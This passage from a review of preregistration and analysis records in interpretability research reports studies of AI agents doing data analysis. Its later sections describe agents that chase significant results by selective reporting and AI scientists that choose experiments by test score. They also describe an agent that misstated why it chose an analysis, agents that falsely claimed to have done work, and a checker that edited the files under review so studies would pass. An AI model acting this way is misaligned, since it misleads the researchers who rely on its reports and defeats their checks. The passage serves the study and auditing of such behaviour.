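They also kept to their plan when it hurt their results. For Gemma, they had registered layers 55 and 58, but the held-out data favored 58 and 60. They scored the registered layers anyway and recorded four near-misses. However, the paper's main text describes layers 58 and 60 as fixed using earlier data, which contradicts the registration appendix.

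A registered prediction can pass because its measure was flawed. Chang and colleagues predicted that two similarly successful attack templates would swap ranks between separate pretraining runs at least twice as often as between copies of one run. The registered measure gave a ratio of 3.14, so the prediction passed. They then noticed that their way of grouping the templates had inflated the ratio. They report both this figure and the one from a better grouping, 1.48, which is below the required 2.

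Many of Shalev Merin's analyses address open questions and result in a label such as "used" or "unclear", so the results can't all be counted as passes or failures. Shalev Merin preregistered 41 of the 71 analyses in the paper's list, including one registered as an amendment. The most useful analysis tested the method itself. A measure meant to detect computed values failed on a case where the model was certainly about to write the value. Shalev Merin worked out why, designed a replacement and froze it before trying it on new cases, where it passed. In later tests on small transformers, the replacement also responded to values that were present but unused, so it can show that a value is present but not that the model uses it.

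Li and Sreedhar froze their registration under a git tag, a named snapshot in a version-control system, and added later changes as dated amendments. They also trained 18 more models, which they have not yet evaluated, and reserved them for two more predictions. Agarwal and colleagues give a date and commit for each of six registrations, made between August 31 and September 15, 2026. Each commit includes the held-out data. Shalev Merin also froze thresholds in commits. Chang and colleagues' appendix on registration gives the order of events but no dates.

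All four papers mark which analyses came later. Shalev Merin's labels are the most detailed, because they separate post hoc analyses that had a rule for interpreting the result before it was known from those with no rule. Chang and colleagues list 11 changes to the registered plans and 11 analyses they chose after seeing data.

### Arguments against preregistration

In medicine, registration protects trials that may be too expensive to repeat. Machine-learning researchers can usually run an experiment again, so replication may seem a better use of their effort than registration. One of Li and Sreedhar's training runs, for example, takes about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor.

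Short runs make selection easy, because a researcher can repeat a 30-minute run until it produces the desired result. Li and Sreedhar therefore registered a rule against adding seeds after reading a verdict. A rerun is convincing when the researcher fixed the analysis beforehand, which takes little time once the code exists.

Researchers must remain free to explore without registering predictions first. They found most of the structures in this field by looking around, and nobody could have registered a prediction of the number helix before seeing a hint of it. Gelman and Loken, who described forking paths, doubted that preregistration could be a general solution. They said that the most important hypotheses in their own applied work could not have been formulated ahead of time.

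The usual reply is to separate exploratory from confirmatory work. Agarwal and colleagues used 1,000 cases to choose layers, directions and pass marks, and kept 2,253 others for the registered tests. Researchers can explore the first set freely as long as they present the results as hypotheses. Splitting the data leaves less for each stage, which matters little when they can run the model on more text but is a real limitation when the data consist of only the twelve months of the year or a handful of model families.

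Registering a single analysis does not solve the problem of forking paths. If the conclusion depends on an arbitrary setting, registering that setting makes the result look firmer without making it less arbitrary. Registering only one of Mahale's circuit searches on GPT-2 small, for example, would have hidden the disagreement among them. Researchers can instead register a grid of reasonable settings and a rule for combining the results, as Jiang and Zhang did with a grid for their Mamba models. This takes more compute, but it tests both the claim and how much it depends on the settings.

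**Researchers can explore the data first and register their predictions afterwards.** Neither a Git commit nor a public registry can rule this out. A commit's date is also unreliable until an outside party holds a copy, because Git takes the date from the author's computer, and the author can change it. The best protection is to use data that did not exist when the predictions were registered, such as activations from a model released later. Failed predictions, like those in the study of representational convergence, are also reassuring, because someone who had already seen the results would be unlikely to register predictions that contradicted them.

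The psychologist Mark Rubin argued in 2025 that a registered plan loses its statistical advantage if researchers may depart from it after seeing the data, because the data can then influence their choice of analysis (the "forking paths" problem). The 11 changes in Chang and colleagues' study suggest that deviations are common even in careful work.

Rubin is right that nobody can calculate an exact error rate after such changes. Readers can still judge their effect if the researchers publish the original rule, the change, the reason for it and both results. In the case of the attack templates, the change turned a pass into a failure, so it can't have been made to rescue the prediction. A change that turned a failure into a pass would deserve more suspicion, and the safest response is to test the revised rule on fresh data, as Shalev Merin did.

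Rubin also argues that preregistration does not make a test more severe in Karl Popper's sense. Severity in this sense depends on how improbable the result would be if the theory were false, which readers can judge regardless of when the prediction was made. The circle of months supports his argument, since predicting the circle in a registration would not make it better evidence of a special calendar mechanism. But readers can learn from a registration whether the researcher picked the measure because it gave the desired result, which they can't learn from the theory alone.

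## Records of the analyses run by people and AI agents

A registration fixes the plan, but readers also need to know what the researcher ran. People rarely keep a full record, because exploring data involves many small attempts. AI agents that write and run analysis code can log every attempt automatically, but they also make each attempt so easy that a researcher can run thousands and report only the best one.

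### Agents that reach opposite conclusions

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) tests whether an AI agent's assigned beliefs change its findings. The paper's data come from political science, public health, psychology and biology, not interpretability. One question was whether immigration lowers public support for the welfare state, which 42 human teams had answered from the same survey data in an earlier study. Teams with anti-immigration views tended to find that it does, while pro-immigration teams tended to find the opposite.

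Each agent received a paragraph stating its beliefs and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. It ran ten rounds of ten analyses and then chose one of the 100 to report. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. Agents with opposite beliefs reported opposite effects, and the average gap between them was 72% of the gap between the human teams. When the researchers removed any real relationship by shuffling the immigration figures among countries and years, a smaller gap remained.

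In the logs, the two groups of agents had nearly identical results after the first round. The gap widened as they tried different analyses, and widened again when each agent picked its final result. For example, two agents got almost the same small negative estimate. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and added controls for them.

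Both reactions are defensible, so a reviewer who reads only the final report has little to object to. A second AI system passed 137 of the 160 final reports across all four fields. In a sample of 40 reports, 31 got a pass from at least two of three human reviewers with statistical training.

The effect of personas may not hold for newer models. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, reproduced it with the original model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. But with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona.

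### The m-value and the Agentic Bootstrap

Miao and colleagues also used the logs to measure how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have run on the same data. They call this measure the m-value, short for "multiverse value", and estimate it with a procedure called the Agentic Bootstrap:

1. A language model writes personas with opposing beliefs about the question, plus a neutral one.
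2. Several agents with each persona analyse the data and log every analysis they try. For the immigration question, 60 agents produced about 6,000.
3. Other agents review the analyses and discard those with major errors, which left 4,392.
4. The researcher compares the reported result t with the results of the remaining analyses:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of results ≤ t) and (share of results ≥ t)

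An m-value compares a result with other analyses of the same data, not with new datasets as a p-value does. One anti-immigration team reported a z-score (the estimate divided by its standard error) of −12.2. This result had an m-value of 0.03, so about 1.5% of the agents' analyses gave a result at least that low.

If the human teams had reported typical analyses, about 5% of their results would have had m-values below 0.05. Instead, 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. Miao and colleagues interpret the excess as a sign of selective reporting. It could also reflect a difference between people and agents, since about a fifth of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that no agent tried. The 897 human results came from only 42 teams, so a few unusual teams could account for much of the excess.

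An m-value also depends on who explores the possible analyses. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding an extremely anti-immigration persona could make a strongly negative result look ordinary without any change to the result or the data. Miao and colleagues therefore define the m-value relative to a declared set of analyses. Rebuilding that set with a different agent and model left 93% of the human results on the same side of the 0.05 threshold.

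### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues developed selective replay, a method that corrects a p-value for selection, which an m-value does not do. It reruns the agent on altered data to measure how much the agent's choice of analysis depends on the result.

Suppose there is no real effect, and an agent reports an analysis with probability 1 − p, where p is the analysis's p-value. The agent then reports the analysis half the time overall, but 97.5% of the time when p is below 0.05. The ratio of these rates, 1.95, is the selection multiplier. As a result, 0.05 × 1.95 = 9.75% of the reported p-values will be below 0.05, instead of 5%. Multiplying a reported p-value by the multiplier for that p-value corrects it.

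For a real agent, the researcher has to estimate the multiplier:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports an analysis with p-value p.
2. The researcher draws random subsamples of the data and runs the agent's saved code on each. A subsample is favourable if its p-value is no larger than p.
3. Fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt, analyse some favourable subsamples and some of the others. The researcher records the share of each group, f and g, in which the agent chooses the original analysis again.
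4. The corrected p-value is

p × f / (p × f + (1 − p) × g)

The denominator estimates how often the agent would choose this analysis if there were no effect, since a dataset would then be favourable with probability p.

Gunsilius and colleagues tried this on data from a well-known 1994 study of minimum wages in fast-food restaurants. They asked GPT-6-Luna for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. The model reported that a higher minimum wage had raised employment, with p = 0.0252. It chose the same analysis again for 12.6% of the favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others. The multiplier was therefore 1.72, which gave a corrected p-value of 0.043.

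Selection was much stronger when the agents could choose among many outcomes. The researchers simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect, and asked the agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result for 97 of 99 datasets. The rates for three other models were 88% (GPT-6.1-Sol), 74% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) and 54% (Claude Opus 5.5). The researchers also took data from a real study of workplace wellness and shuffled who had received the programme. GPT-6-Luna found a significant effect in all 34 of these datasets. Selective replay lowered GPT-6-Luna's false positive rate to 5.1% on the simulated data and 5.9% across three real studies.

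On the minimum-wage data, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with the most compelling result because choosing the smallest p-value from about 30 would overstate the evidence. Its multiplier was close to 1, even after the researchers disguised the data so that the model would not recognise the famous study. But the same model reported false findings in 74% of the simulated trials, so an agent's restraint on one task is a poor guide to its behaviour on another.

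Agents sometimes correct their own p-values for the number of tests they ran. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, whereas selective replay gave 0.053. When the researchers reran the agent on subsamples, its count ranged from 6 to 194. Even an accurate count omits the analyses the agent would have run on different data (the problem of forking paths).

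Selective replay took 640 agent runs for each simulated dataset. It gave no estimate for 19 of the 99 datasets because no rerun chose the original analysis. The method also assumes that agents describe their analyses accurately and that nobody changed the prompt after seeing a result.

### What carries over to interpretability

An interpretability researcher can let an agent choose layers, prompts and metrics as freely as these agents chose survey questions and control variables. No published study has measured m-values or selection multipliers for interpretability claims, so the percentages above may not apply. The methods should work for some claims but not for others.

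Researchers can calculate an m-value only when results share a numerical scale, such as a probe's accuracy or the number of months in calendar order, so they can't calculate one for a claim that a behaviour is located in the early layers. For a claim like that, they could instead report the share of analyses that lead to it, which Mahale's grid of circuit searches on GPT-2 small makes possible.

A typical result can still be an artefact. If every agent plots the layers of a network with PCA, most will find the parabola that a random walk produces, and it will have a high m-value. Selective replay won't remove the parabola, because it corrects for the choice of analysis but assumes that the chosen test has a suitable null.

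Selective replay also needs data that a researcher can divide into independent units, such as thousands of unrelated prompts. It would not work on the twelve months of the year. When a researcher can get more prompts, testing on new prompts is better than replay. In simulations with a modest real effect, the agents' chosen analyses detected an effect in 68% of new datasets, while selective replay confirmed one 49% of the time. Replay is more useful when the data are fixed, as with an old benchmark.

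### AI scientists that select on test scores

Some AI systems run research projects from the idea to the finished paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested whether two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose which experiment to pursue by its score on the test data. The test data should play no part in that choice.

The researchers took five experiments from each of 20 projects. Within each project, the experiments ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. The researchers then reversed the test scores, so that the best experiment had the worst test score, and left everything else unchanged. Each system chose among five experiments 200 times with the original scores and 200 times with the reversed ones.

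| System and test scores | Chose the best experiment by training and validation | Chose the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, original | 78.5% | 1.0% |
| Agent Laboratory, reversed | 43.5% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, original | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, reversed | 31.5% | 49.0% |

A system that ignored the test scores would have made the same choices both times. Both systems are from 2025 and used models that are now old. Hiding the test scores from the component that makes the choice would be a simple fix, but a reader of the finished paper could not tell that the scores had influenced the choice.

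Luo and colleagues measured how much a record of the analysis would help a reader find faults in it. They asked a language model to detect four faults, including selection on test scores, using sets of projects in which half had the fault. When given only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, which is close to chance. When given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time, though it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. The researchers had inserted some of the faults themselves, and these may be easier or harder to find than naturally occurring ones.

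### Running the code of interpretability studies

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to interpretability. Their system, MechEvalAgent, reads a study's text, runs its code on its data, and tests whether the finding extends to a new model or new inputs. They tried it on 30 studies, of which 20 were produced by AI agents and 10 were human researchers' published code.

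Human experts who followed the same checklists found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of them and another 51 that the experts had missed. Its verdicts agreed with the experts' more than 80% of the time, compared with about 45% for versions that could not run the code. The problems included:

- **A conclusion that contradicted the result.** An agent wrote that its evidence strongly supported a circuit for naming the recipient in a sentence, but the circuit's score was −4.2% of the full model's.
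- **A circuit that mattered less than chance.** Removing a circuit for recognising unanswerable questions had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components.
- **An undisclosed subset.** An agent evaluated a circuit on only the first 20 examples and reported a correlation of 0.66. On the full dataset it was 0.72.
- **Missing code.** The published code for a human-written paper on erasing concepts from models lacked the probe analysis and the tests against attacks.

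In the third case, the hidden choice made the result look worse, so someone looking only for inflated results would not have suspected it.

More than 90% of the studies failed at least one reproducibility check, but this does not mean that 90% of the findings were wrong. Many failures were coding errors, which agents often fixed a few lines later. The system also ran three times and counted a check as failed if the study failed it in any run. The experts, who were three of the paper's authors, found 20 problems that the system missed. In one, an agent presented a neuron's score on a translation task as its average over all tasks.

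### A proposal for auditable experiments

Running the code won't settle a dispute when both sides' results reproduce. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), a position paper at the ACL conference, uses as its main example the two conflicting accounts of group multiplication, which a third paper later reconciled.

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can add replications, failed attempts and criticisms to a paper at any time. Much of this material is now in chat servers and social media threads, where it is easily lost. Practices that prove useful on the platform, such as running every method on a null baseline, would become guidelines. The platform would also link each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. If someone later showed that a way of altering prompts was misleading, readers could find every claim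 that relied on it.

The proposal is untested, and its main example supports only part of it. Complete logs from the first two teams would not have resolved their disagreement, because both had found real patterns. Resolving it took new mathematics and a test of both accounts on the same networks. A shared platform might have prompted someone to run that test sooner.

### What a complete record contains

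| Entry | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every run, with its code, settings, random seed and result, including crashes and abandoned attempts | Count the analyses and see which ones the paper left out |
| The exact model checkpoint and data files | Repeat any run |
| Every instruction to the agent, with the time | See whether the researcher changed the question after seeing a result |
| Every use of the held-out data | Judge how far repeated use has weakened the test |
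| The runs behind each claim | Find the claims that fall if a run proves faulty |
| Analyses outside the agent, including plots the researcher looked at | Account for the researcher's own forking paths |

The record has to include the code because written summaries leave out choices. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) calls a choice that appears in the code but not in the text a silent decision. The paper's tool extracts choices from agents' code and links each one to the lines that carry it out. A form with fixed categories is not enough either, because in a study of AI analysts that the paper cites, about a third of 1,120 recorded choices did not fit the categories the researchers had prepared.

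A log kept by the researcher's own agent is better than none, but the researcher controls it. They can run the agent ten times, delete nine sessions and publish a complete log of the tenth. Depositing a digital fingerprint of the log with an outside party proves that nobody has changed the log since, but it doesn't prove that the log includes every session.

An agent's own explanations can also be wrong. In another test by Gunsilius and colleagues, GPT-6-Luna compared six measures of welfare support and wrote in its log that this was a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". It then reported the measure with the clearest estimate, and replay showed that it was 2.42 times as likely to choose that analysis when the result was favourable. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) described agents that claimed to have removed components from a model when their code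 had not done so. Early versions of MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files under review so that a study would pass, although their instructions forbade it.

A third party can prevent some of this by running the agent on its own server and recording each command from outside, where neither the agent nor the researcher can edit the log. But it can't see work done elsewhere. Anyone can download GPT-2, explore it on a laptop for a month and then open an official session that runs only the analysis that gave the best result. A company that keeps a model's weights private could log every access to its activations, but it has a stake in what researchers find there. For an open model, the third party can instead run the finished analysis on data that the researcher has never had.
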